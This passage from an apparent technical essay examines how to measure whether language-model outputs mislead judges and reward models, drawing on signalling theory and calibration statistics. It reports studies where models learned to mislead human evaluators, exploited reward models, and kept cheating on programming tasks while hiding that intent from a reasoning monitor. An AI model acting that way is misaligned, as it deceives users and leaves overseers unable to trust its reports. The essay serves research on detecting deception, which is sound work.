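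On RewardBench, the probes did worse than stated confidence for all six judges. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' conservative estimates, which they consider desirable where false positives are harmful. Put more simply, the probes had learned how often each judge was right on harder questions and applied that rate to easier ones, so corrections that were accurate on the harder questions were too pessimistic on the easier ones.

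### The analyst's belief and the receiver's

A fitted probability is what an analyst should believe about an answer after seeing the judge's reading, and it may differ from what the judge believes. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 on 100 questions, and A is true on only 20 of them. The fitted probability is 0.2, so an analyst who sees another 0.9 from this judge should think A is probably false. But the judge acts on its own 0.9, so it will still accept the paragraph arguing for A, and a sender rewarded for acceptance will still get the reward.

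Calibrated probabilities need not be beliefs, because almost anything that correlates with correctness can be recalibrated. If 60% of answers longer than 200 words are right and 40% of shorter ones are, a function of length alone gives calibrated probabilities. The probes' probabilities may not be the judge's beliefs either, even though the probes read the judge's own activations. The probes learned from the labels which patterns go with correct verdicts, and the judge may not use those patterns when it decides.

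The two beliefs coincide if a developer uses the fitted probability to make the decision, for instance by accepting only answers with a fitted probability above 0.8. The receiver is then the judge and the fitted function together, and the corrected number guides its act. If the developer just keeps the highest-scoring response to each question, the correction doesn't affect which response is kept.

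### Fireflies that have adjusted

The gap between these two beliefs also appears in signalling theory, in the case of the fireflies that imitate a mating flash to catch prey. The essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* works through an imaginary version with numbers. A male approaching a new patch of forest has these credences about what is there:

| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
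| After a flash, when predators have only just begun to imitate it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, once males have adjusted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Suppose a predator sent the flash. The male that has not adjusted lowers his credence in the truth from 1/6 to 0, so the flash misleads him badly. The male that has adjusted raises his from 1/6 to 1/3, because the flash only rules out the possibility that nothing is there, just as the empty cup ruled out one place for the ball. His log score improves from 1.79 to 1.10, and his Brier score, summed over the three states, from 1.06 to 0.89. On the account that Fallis and Lewis defend, the flash doesn't mislead him and therefore cannot deceive him.

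A receiver recalibrated on the current sender is like the male that has adjusted, while a judge's raw reading is like that of a naive receiver, or of one that adjusted to other senders. In the running example, the sender argues for the true answer 70% of the time. After reading the paragraph for A, a naive judge might move from 0.5 to 0.95, while a recalibrated one would move to 0.7. If B is true, the naive judge's log loss is 2.30 nats higher than if it had stayed at 0.5, and the recalibrated judge's is 0.51 nats higher. Averaged over true and false paragraphs, the naive judge's log loss is 0.93 nats, so it would do better to ignore this sender and stay at 0.5, where its loss would be 0.69. The recalibrated judge gains slightly from listening, with a mean loss of 0.61.

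One objection is that the predator's flash still seems deceptive, since the male flies towards it and gets eaten. Fallis and Lewis admit this and consider two ways to count the flash as deceptive. The first is to drop the requirement that a misleading signal makes the receiver less accurate, but then a player who learns that the ball isn't under the third cup has been misled. The second is to drop the requirement that deception misleads, so that stopping someone from becoming better informed is enough. Most philosophers would call that keeping someone in the dark rather than deceiving them. Fallis and Lewis therefore accept the odd result that the predator is sneaky but not deceptive.

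Readers of the essay replied that the flash moves the male the wrong way on the question that matters to him, which is whether there is a mate. His credence in a mate doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, although there is none. This objection is stronger than the bare intuition because it shows that the result depends on counting "predator" and "nothing" as separate states. If the only states are "mate" and "no mate", the adjusted male's credence in the truth falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the flash misleads him by every reasonable measure. The running example has only two states, so recalibration makes an argument for the false answer less misleading there but can't make it harmless.

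Another reply describes a search in which the log score and the Brier score disagree, as they can in the cup game. An object is equally likely to lie to the north, south, east or west. The seeker knows that two thirds of witnesses tell the truth about where it is and the rest name the opposite direction. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says "south". The seeker now gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, and walks the wrong way. Her probability for north has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, so her log score has improved from 1.39 to 1.10, but her summed Brier score has worsened from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the two scores, so their account doesn't settle this case.

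Fallis and Lewis have since changed their answer about mimicry. *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) offers a new account of what a signal means, on which mimicry both misleads and deceives the receiver. Skyrms and Barrett, the essay reports, had also looked for the answer in a signal's meaning, which they take from the situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. Only males and their mates share an interest in the flash, so it means "mate here", and a predator that sends it is signaling something false however well the males have adjusted.

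Artiga and Paternotte (2023) reach the same conclusion with a different argument in *Deception as Mimicry*. They consider a trait deceptive if its function is to partially copy some model and thereby cause the state in the receiver that the model would cause, but with false content. The predator's flash copies a mate's flash, and its function is to make the male represent a mate where there is none. They think game-theoretic definitions go wrong because senders and receivers in game theory have payoffs and strategies but no representations, so the definitions cannot account for misrepresenting the world.

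These later accounts fit the word "deceptive" better, but they are harder to apply to a judge because they require knowing what the judge represents, which a probability doesn't reveal. An analyst can use the numbers to measure accuracy, but must then specify the receiver. Replacing a naive judge's readings with recalibrated ones will make the sender appear to mislead much less, even though neither the sender nor the judge has changed.

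Adjustment also hurts honest senders. A real mate's flash used to raise the male's credence in a mate to 1, and now raises it only to 2/3. In a reply to *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, a reader makes the general point that deceivers depend on the honest use of a signal. Receivers who cannot filter out deceivers must either be misled repeatedly or discount everyone's messages.

### When fewer of the answers are right

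The fitted probability depends on how many of the answers were right to begin with. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Half are right | A tenth are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 450 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 180 |
| Chance that an accepted answer is right | 82% | 33% |
| Chance that a rejected answer is right | 11% | 1% |

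The judge has the same error rates in both columns, but an accepted answer is probably right in one and probably wrong in the other. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4.5 to 1 and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2. In the fitted function, a change of base rate shifts b (here by ln(1/9), or −2.2) and leaves a unchanged. An analyst who knows the new base rate can make this shift without new labels, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

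The base rate is usually unknown, but the judge's verdicts contain information about it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the common practice of reporting the share of answers that a judge accepts as if it were the share that are right. If θ is the true share, the judge in the table accepts

0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.2 + 0.7θ

of the answers. That is 55% when half are right and 27% when a tenth are. This judge overstates accuracy whenever the true share is below two thirds and understates it above. Solving for θ gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

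θ = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts (0.9) and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects (0.8). An acceptance rate of 27% gives (0.27 − 0.2)/0.7, or 10%. The analyst can then use this 10% in the calculation for single answers to get the 33%.

Other corrections fail when the base rate changes. Suppose the labelled cases came from a set in which half the answers were right, and the analyst now applies them to a set in which a tenth are. The methods are those that Lee and colleagues compare, applied to the judge above:

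| Method | Estimated share of right answers (true share 10%) |
|---|---|
| Report the acceptance rate | 27% |
| Reuse the share from the labelled cases | 50% |
| Subtract the judge's average error on the labelled cases | 22% |
| Average the recalibrated probabilities (82% if accepted, 11% if rejected) | 30% |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 10% |

Averaging the recalibrated probabilities does slightly worse than making no correction, because the 82% and the 11% depend on the old base rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where only the last method stayed unbiased when the labelled cases had a different share of right answers.

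The corrected figure can still be imprecise. Lee and colleagues estimated how often six language models beat their opponents on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labelled cases. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but were between 0.18 and 0.27 wide. For all seven judges they examined on this benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.6, using the same number of human labels to estimate the win rate directly would have been more precise. With better judges and easier tasks, the correction becomes the more precise method, and GPT-4.1-mini was good enough for this on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks used human preferences as the ground truth, so the correction estimates what people would have chosen.

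### Selecting the highest score

For a single question, keeping the highest-scoring of many responses doesn't ruin the calibration if the fitted function is accurate for that question and the responses are independent samples. Under those conditions, a response with a given score is equally likely to be right whether or not the other responses scored lower. The highest score may be due to a lucky error, but the fitted probability already allows for such errors.

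The problem arises when the labelled cases mix easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of responses right, and half are hard, with 10% right. The judge gives its top score to half of the right responses and 5% of the wrong ones. With one response per question, 91% of the top-scoring responses are right, largely because most of them come from easy questions. If one top-scoring response is instead selected from 50 per question, nearly every question has one, so half of the selected responses come from hard questions. The selected responses are right 99% of the time on easy questions and 53% on hard ones, which averages to 76%. An analyst who fitted the function to single responses would still expect 91% of them to be right.

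The remedy is to label a sample of winners and fit the function to those. This also helps with scores higher than any in the original labelled cases, where the logistic curve keeps rising towards 1 with no data to support it.

### Training against the score

Unlike selection among responses a model already writes, training changes what the model writes, so the judge's error rates can change too. Suppose half of all answers are right before and after training, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones throughout, but training raises the share of wrong answers it accepts from 20% to 40%. The acceptance rate rises from 55% to 65%, which looks like progress, but the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 82% to 69%. Rogan and Gladen's correction, still using the old error rates, gives an estimate that 64% of all answers are right, when the true share is still 50%.

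Lee and colleagues assume that these rates stay fixed because evaluators use the same judge and prompt for the labelled cases and the test. This is reasonable when the answers come from a model that is merely new to the judge. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left some language models' outputs out of their judge's training data, its accuracy on those models' answers changed by one percentage point or less in 30 of 36 comparisons, and the largest fall was 3 points. But none of those models had been trained to score well with that judge. The assumption is much weaker for a model that has been, because such training favours whatever the judge accepts, right or wrong.

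In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a reward model's score can diverge from quality. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised responses against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. A function fitted at the start to convert scores into confidence would have given rising confidence even as the gold score fell.

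Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar change with people as the judges, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators had a few minutes to check a computer program or an answer to a question about a long passage. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model convinced evaluators more often but was no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on the passages and 18% on the programs. Labels for the model's outputs from before this training would have overstated how reliable the evaluators were after it.

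A receiver can also keep learning while the sender learns. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that it accepted, then retrained the verifier and repeated the process. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. A verifier that learns from new incorrect solutions can improve its ranking as well as its probabilities, so retraining does more here than recalibration. But it also needs an answer key in every round, and many subjects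 other than school mathematics lack one.

Later work shows what can happen when the sender is trained and the receiver stays fixed. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training whenever a second model, the monitor, read its written reasoning and detected an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but the monitor detected far less of it. An analyst with fresh labels would trust the monitor's "no cheating" verdicts less but still could not tell which were false, because recalibration lowers the probability equally for every case with the same reading.

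## Measuring deception with these readings

A corrected reading describes a receiver at one moment. Measuring how far a message misled it means comparing two such readings.

### Before and after the message

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write out the claim in full and keep the same wording throughout.
2. Read the receiver's probability for the claim in a fresh run without the message.
3. Show the message in another fresh run and read the probability again.
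4. Score both readings against the truth and take the difference.
5. Repeat this on many questions, including some on which the sender argues for the true answer.

The fifth step is there because even an honest sender sometimes argues for the wrong answer, while deception, on Skyrms's account, is systematic.

Suppose B is true and the judge starts at 0.5. After reading the paragraph for A, it gives A a token probability of 0.98. Recalibration on the 490-pair test would lower that to 0.61.

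| Probability of A after the paragraph | Log score worsens by | Brier score worsens by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (raw) | 3.22 nats | 0.71 |
| 0.61 (corrected) | 0.25 nats | 0.12 |

The raw reading makes the paragraph look 13 times as harmful as the corrected reading does by the log score, but about 6 times as harmful by the Brier score. The log score magnifies overconfidence because its slope is 1/p, where p is the credence in the true answer. That slope is 2.6 at a credence of 0.39 and 50 at 0.02, while the Brier score's slope never exceeds 2.

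A few extreme readings can also dominate an average. Suppose 95 of 100 paragraphs each cause the receiver a loss of 0.25 nats, and the other five each leave it with a probability of 0.0001 for the true answer. Each of those five causes a loss of 8.5 nats, and together they make up nearly two thirds of the total.

The researcher has to correct both readings or neither. If the raw probability of A rises from 0.90 to 0.98, the straight-line correction for the 490 pairs gives 0.54 and 0.61, so the paragraph still misleads the judge. Correcting only the second reading would make the probability of A seem to fall from 0.90 to 0.61, as if the paragraph had helped. The same correction may not suit both readings, because a judge may be more or less overconfident without a paragraph, so the labelled cases should include some questions without paragraphs.

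### What each reading can supply

| Reading | Available before the message? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability for a named answer | Yes | Often far too extreme |
| Share of sampled verdicts for that answer | Yes | Needs many samples |
| Stated probability for a named answer | Yes | Rounding can hide small changes |
| "Is this response correct?" | No | The claim is about the message |
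| Reward score | No | There is no response to score |

A reward score has no prior because a reward model scores responses, and before the message there is no response to score. A researcher could submit an empty response, but its score would mostly measure how much raters dislike empty replies. The researcher could instead choose another response as a baseline.

One option is to score the bare answers, "A" and "B", without any argument. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to five responses to the same question:

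| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| "A" alone | 1.0 |
| "B" alone | 1.4 |
| A neutral paragraph that describes both answers | 2.2 |
| The paragraph for A | 3.0 |
| The paragraph for B | 2.9 |

Answer A scores 0.4 below answer B when neither comes with an argument, and 1.6 above B when only A does. If the reward model was trained with an answer key, the logistic function converts these gaps into credences in A of 0.40 and 0.83, which can serve as the receiver's prior and posterior.

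With ordinary preference labels, the change of 2.0 is harder to interpret. The paragraph for B also scores 1.5 more than the bare "B", so most of the gain probably comes from a general preference for explanations over one-word replies. Subtracting the 1.5 leaves the argument for A with an advantage of 0.5, which could still come from better writing.

A neutral paragraph is closer in length and style to the message, which removes some of that problem. The paragraph for A scores 0.8 above the neutral one. But nobody knows what credence the neutral score corresponds to, so the comparison gives only a direction. Even the direction is doubtful, because the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedging, and a neutral paragraph hedges by design. A neutral paragraph is more useful with a judge, where it can show how far the judge's probability moves when the judge is given any text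 on the question at all.

### Comparison with another available message

The economist Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, drops the prior altogether. On his definition, a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver's beliefs nearer the truth. Formally, message m is deceptive compared with message n if

beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × (beliefs that give the truth zero)

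where p is less than 1 and the beliefs after n give the truth some probability. In other words, m dilutes what n would have conveyed with something entirely false.

Suppose B is true, and the receiver's credence in B would be 0.3 after the paragraph for A, 0.5 after silence and 0.7 after the paragraph for B. The paragraph for A is deceptive, with p = 3/7. Silence is also deceptive, with p = 5/7, although it doesn't change the receiver's credence.

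Sobel gives two reasons for not comparing the receiver's beliefs with the prior. First, if the beliefs change by the same amount whatever the sender writes, this comparison can classify a message as deceptive even though the choice of message made no difference. Second, the sender sometimes cannot avoid deceiving by that standard. This requires a receiver that doesn't update rationally, which is quite possible with a judge. If a judge's credence in B falls from 0.9 to 0.6 whenever it reads any paragraph, even the best argument for B will count as misleading. Under Sobel's definition, at least one message is always non-deceptive, provided the number of messages is finite.

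The two baselines can also disagree about half-truths. When the amphibious female sends the signal she shares with terrestrial females, the male's credence in the truth rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so she has informed him relative to the prior. On Sobel's definition, the shared signal is deceptive if she also had a third signal that meant "amphibious", but not if there were only two signals.

This dependence on the available messages causes trouble with language models, which can write almost anything. Suppose a paragraph for B raises the judge's credence in B to 0.90, but another of the model's responses would have raised it to 0.95. The first paragraph literally meets the definition of deception, and the more responses the researcher samples, the fewer will count as non-deceptive. It seems better to fix one alternative in advance, such as a plain statement of the true answer, and to report that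 comparison alongside the change from the prior. Sobel also defines deception by how the sender expects the receiver to respond, so a judge's readings fit his definition only if the sender could have anticipated them.

A reward model suits comparisons between two messages because it was trained to make them. In the example, the paragraph for A scores 0.1 higher than the paragraph for B. This gap shows which argument scores higher, but it doesn't give the receiver's beliefs after each paragraph, which Sobel's definition requires.

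| Baseline for the paragraph for A | Result | Does the prompt constant cancel? | What the result gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | From −0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | A size, if the labels came from an answer key |
| Neutral paragraph | 0.8 higher | Yes | A direction |
| Paragraph for B | 0.1 higher | Yes | A direction |

### When one number is both belief and payoff

Fallis and Lewis test separately whether a message misleads the receiver and whether it benefits the sender. In reinforcement learning, the reward score already measures the benefit. If a researcher also treats that score as the receiver's belief, both tests use the same number, and every false response with a high score counts as deceptive.

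Three paragraphs for the false answer A show what this hides:

| Paragraph | Judge's credence in A | Reward compared with the average response | Misleads and benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charming, with no real argument | Stays at 0.5 | 0.9 higher | Benefits only |
| Persuasive but dull | Rises to 0.7 | 0.5 lower | Misleads only |
| Persuasive and charming | Rises to 0.7 | 0.9 higher | Both |

The first and third paragraphs would count as deceptive, and the second as harmless, if we used the reward score alone. With a separate measure of belief, only the third meets both conditions.

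*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) presents an economic model in which the sender's payoff is the receiver's belief, so the sender always gains from a higher belief. The model measures deception separately from this payoff, as the squared distance between the receiver's belief and the belief that the sender's own information supports. If the sender's evidence gives A a probability of 0.7 and the sender's message brings the receiver's belief to 0.7, there is no deception, even if A turns out to be false. If the sender's evidence gives A a probability of only 0.1 and the message still brings the receiver's belief to 0.7, the deception measure is 0.36. The measure doesn't count honest mistakes as deception, but applying it to a language model would require a reading of the sender's belief as well as the receiver's.

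A researcher can measure the receiver's belief by asking a judge that is not used in training about a specific claim. They can measure the sender's benefit by comparing the response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The two measures should come from different models where possible, because one model's bias toward confident prose could raise both.

The researcher needs a further test to find out whether the false belief explains the benefit. They can reveal the true answer, as with Maya and Tom, by adding it to the prompt, and then score the paragraphs again. If the paragraph for A led by 0.1 before and now trails by 1.5, its advantage depended on the reward model not having the answer. If it still leads by 0.1, style is the better explanation. The new prompt may have a different constant, so only the gaps between scores are comparable across the two prompts.

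This test resembles Sobel's definition of a bluff. He calls a message a charade if the sender would do better by sending a different one to a receiver who knew the truth. A bluff is a charade that is also deceptive. The standard example is a large bet on a poor hand in poker, because the bettor would lose if the other players could see the cards.

### Belief misalignment in dialogues

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies a before-and-after measure to conversations between language models. In each conversation, one model is given a goal and the facts, and the other is a listener that isn't told to be suspicious. In the four tasks, a seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two negotiators divide books, hats and balls. In the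 house task, the facts are whether the house is big, has a garage, has a basement, has a backyard and is in a quiet neighbourhood.

The researchers call their measure belief misalignment:

(distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) / number of the speaker's messages

The distance is the sum of the listener's errors over all the facts. If a buyer starts with two of the five facts wrong and ends with none wrong after three messages, the result is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. A positive result means the listener ended further from the truth.

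Intermediate beliefs cancel, so a lie that the speaker later corrects does not affect the score. The score is also divided by the number of messages, so two new errors score 0.5 after four messages and 0.25 after eight. If the beliefs are probabilities, the distance is not a proper score, because it can reward overconfidence. When a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true, a listener who gives it 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while one who is certain of it has an expected error of 0.30. Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this by recording each belief as 0 or 1, but a shift from 0.5 to 0.7 is then recorded as either no change or a complete change of mind.

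To test the measure, 20 annotators rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 dialogues. The table gives each measure's correlation with their ratings:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret: how much the listener's beliefs changed, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Share of messages that a judge called deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages that a judge called false | 0.609 |
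| Judge's rating of deceptiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment did best, with a correlation of 0.788, but with only 60 dialogues the 95% interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.87. The second measure doesn't use the truth at all and did almost as well, so the comparison is weak evidence that belief misalignment did best because it measures distance from the truth.

The paper's abstract reports that language models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns, and that models trained with human feedback still deceive "at a rate of 43% on average". These figures appear to come from different measures. Averaged over the four tasks, the share of messages that the judge labelled deceptive is 0.263, and the normalised belief misalignment is 0.426. If that is where the 43% comes from, it isn't a share of turns, and comparing it with the 26% would wrongly suggest that human feedback had increased deception.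 In the paper's results for individual models, misalignment averages 0.41 for the six instruction-tuned models and 0.43 for the two base models. Instruction tuning raised misalignment for both Llama models in the house task but lowered it for both in the nutrition task.

It is also unclear whether an average of 0.43 means that listeners were misled on balance. The researchers rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. If they did this linearly over the measure's full range, a conversation that changed nothing would score 0.5. In the house task, where they report raw results generally between −1 and 0.5, linear rescaling over that range would give it a score of 0.67. An average of 0.43 would then mean that listeners ended closer to the truth, on average, than they started.

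Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a Llama model to reduce misalignment in the house task. Its misalignment score was 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the ordinary instruction-tuned version's 0.49. They report task success separately rather than combining belief and payoff in one number, and it fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues instead gave a misalignment score of 0.25 and a task score of 0.52. However, the first model was rewarded for lowering the misalignment score itself, so some of its improvement may come from learning what changes the output of the model that estimates the listener's beliefs.

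### Whose belief the model reports

The beliefs in this study are a language model's best guesses about what the listener believed about each fact, based on the dialogue and the listener's private instructions. These guesses can be wrong even when the listener's own belief is definite.

One of the paper's examples shows the problem. A charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen in Kenya. In this version of the task, the charity does plan the kitchen and has raised $50,000, but it does not have high administrative costs or a passionate team of 25, and it has not yet helped 100 children. The conversation's measured misalignment is 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to omission. They say the worker avoided the charity's weaknesses, so the donor came to believe that it had already helped 100 children.

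But according to the published estimates, the donor already believed this before the worker wrote anything. During the conversation, the donor supposedly comes to hold two other false beliefs: that the charity has high administrative costs, which the worker never mentioned, and that it is not planning the kitchen, which the worker described throughout. The score matches the researchers' judgement that the worker was deceptive, but the errors behind it have nothing to do with the omission.

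Something similar happens in the nutrition example. The patient at first believes, correctly, that four methods boost energy. After a reply that covers only protein, the estimated beliefs shrink to protein alone, which is the only method the patient prefers. The model's estimate may reflect what the patient wanted instead of what the patient believed.

The estimates of the listener's beliefs could also be biased towards the truth if the model making them had the true facts in its prompt. The paper states that the judge has these facts for every measure, but it is inconsistent about whether the judge or a separate model estimates the beliefs.

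The listener in these dialogues is a language model, so the researchers could have given a copy of it the same conversation and asked it directly about each fact. They could also have checked whether the reported beliefs predict its choices. A buyer who wants a garage and supposedly believes the house has one should be more willing to visit. If the estimates don't predict such decisions, there is little reason to treat them as the listener's beliefs, however well the scores match human ratings.

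### Inferring the best response from messages

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that doesn't involve asking any model what the receiver believes. Eight language models act as advisers in a game that Crawford and Sobel introduced in 1982. The adviser learns a number between 0 and 1 and sends the receiver a message about it. The receiver then tries to choose the same number, while the adviser wants the choice to be higher than the true number by a known amount, the bias. In theory, the most informative stable arrangement is for the adviser to reveal only which range contains the number. There are seven ranges when the bias is 0.01 but only two when it is 0.12.

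The researchers collected 39,569 messages and fitted a decoder that predicts the true number from each message. Its prediction is the receiver's best choice given how these advisers write, which is a belief in Skyrms's thin sense.

The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias. With a true number of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, the message would be "0.52". A receiver calibrated on such messages would subtract 0.12 and choose 0.40, so the exaggeration would neither mislead it nor help the adviser. A receiver that took the message literally would choose 0.52, which is what the adviser wants. By Sobel's definitions, the message is a lie in both cases because its accepted meaning is false, but only the literal receiver is deceived.

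Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the information in the messages and "not the beliefs of any specific receiver". The benchmark therefore measures what a well-adjusted receiver could learn from the messages. To find out how much a particular judge or user is misled, a researcher still has to measure that receiver's beliefs.

The decoder can also be wrong. In one condition, the researchers told each model how many ranges the theory predicts. GPT-5.5, with a bias of 0.01, then stated the exact theoretical ranges in 80% of its messages. The original decoder took the first number it found, so "Interval 7" became 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 became 0.51. This decoder scored the messages at 0.170 on a scale where 1 is full information. A decoder that distinguished the formats scored them at 0.540, close to the theoretical 0.529. Nothing in the original analysis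 revealed the mistake. The researchers found it by checking the message text directly, and recommend such a check for any benchmark that relies on a fitted decoder.

### When simplification looks like deception

The philosopher Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects to judging signals one at a time. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly running a communication channel. Their interests partly conflict, so they may settle on a code that gives neither of them everything they want. Some signals in a fair code will mislead the receiver in some states.

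His example uses the payoffs from the story of terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females. Terrestrial females send a shared signal 70% of the time and otherwise identify themselves. Amphibious females send the shared signal 30% of the time and otherwise send the same signal as aquatic females. The average payoffs are 7.33 for the female and 9.33 for the male. Each payoff is halfway between what that party would get under its own favourite arrangement and what it would get under the other's.

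When an amphibious female sends the shared signal, the male's credence in the truth falls from 1/3 to 0.3, and she gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would have got from full disclosure. The signal is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition. Other measures give the same result, since the log score worsens by about 0.11 nats and the summed Brier score by 0.31. Martínez accepts that this may be deception, but he objects to calling it manipulation when the whole arrangement treats both parties equally.

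Part of the answer is to measure the whole code as well as its individual signals. In this example, the male's average log loss falls from 1.10 without signals to 0.59 with them, although one message in ten increases his loss. A researcher who reported only the misleading messages would miss that the signals help the male on average. The fifth step of the procedure guards against this by including messages that argue for the true answer.

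The essay *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* accepts the mathematics but argues that a single signal can still be deceptive. It distinguishes maps made to reflect what matters for a decision from maps made to control someone else's decision. Its example is a health agency that advises the public against buying masks so that doctors will have enough. The advice might allocate masks well, but it is designed to control what people do. A reader adds that the agency loses credibility, which weakens its next message. A measurement based on one message leaves out this loss of credibility.

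The cooperative reading also assumes that both parties help shape the code. Martínez points out that a receiver has power too, because it can withhold the acts the sender wants. A male that learns to ignore a signal can force the females to change it. A fixed reward model cannot learn to ignore a signal, so any code that emerges in training is not a compromise between it and the language model.
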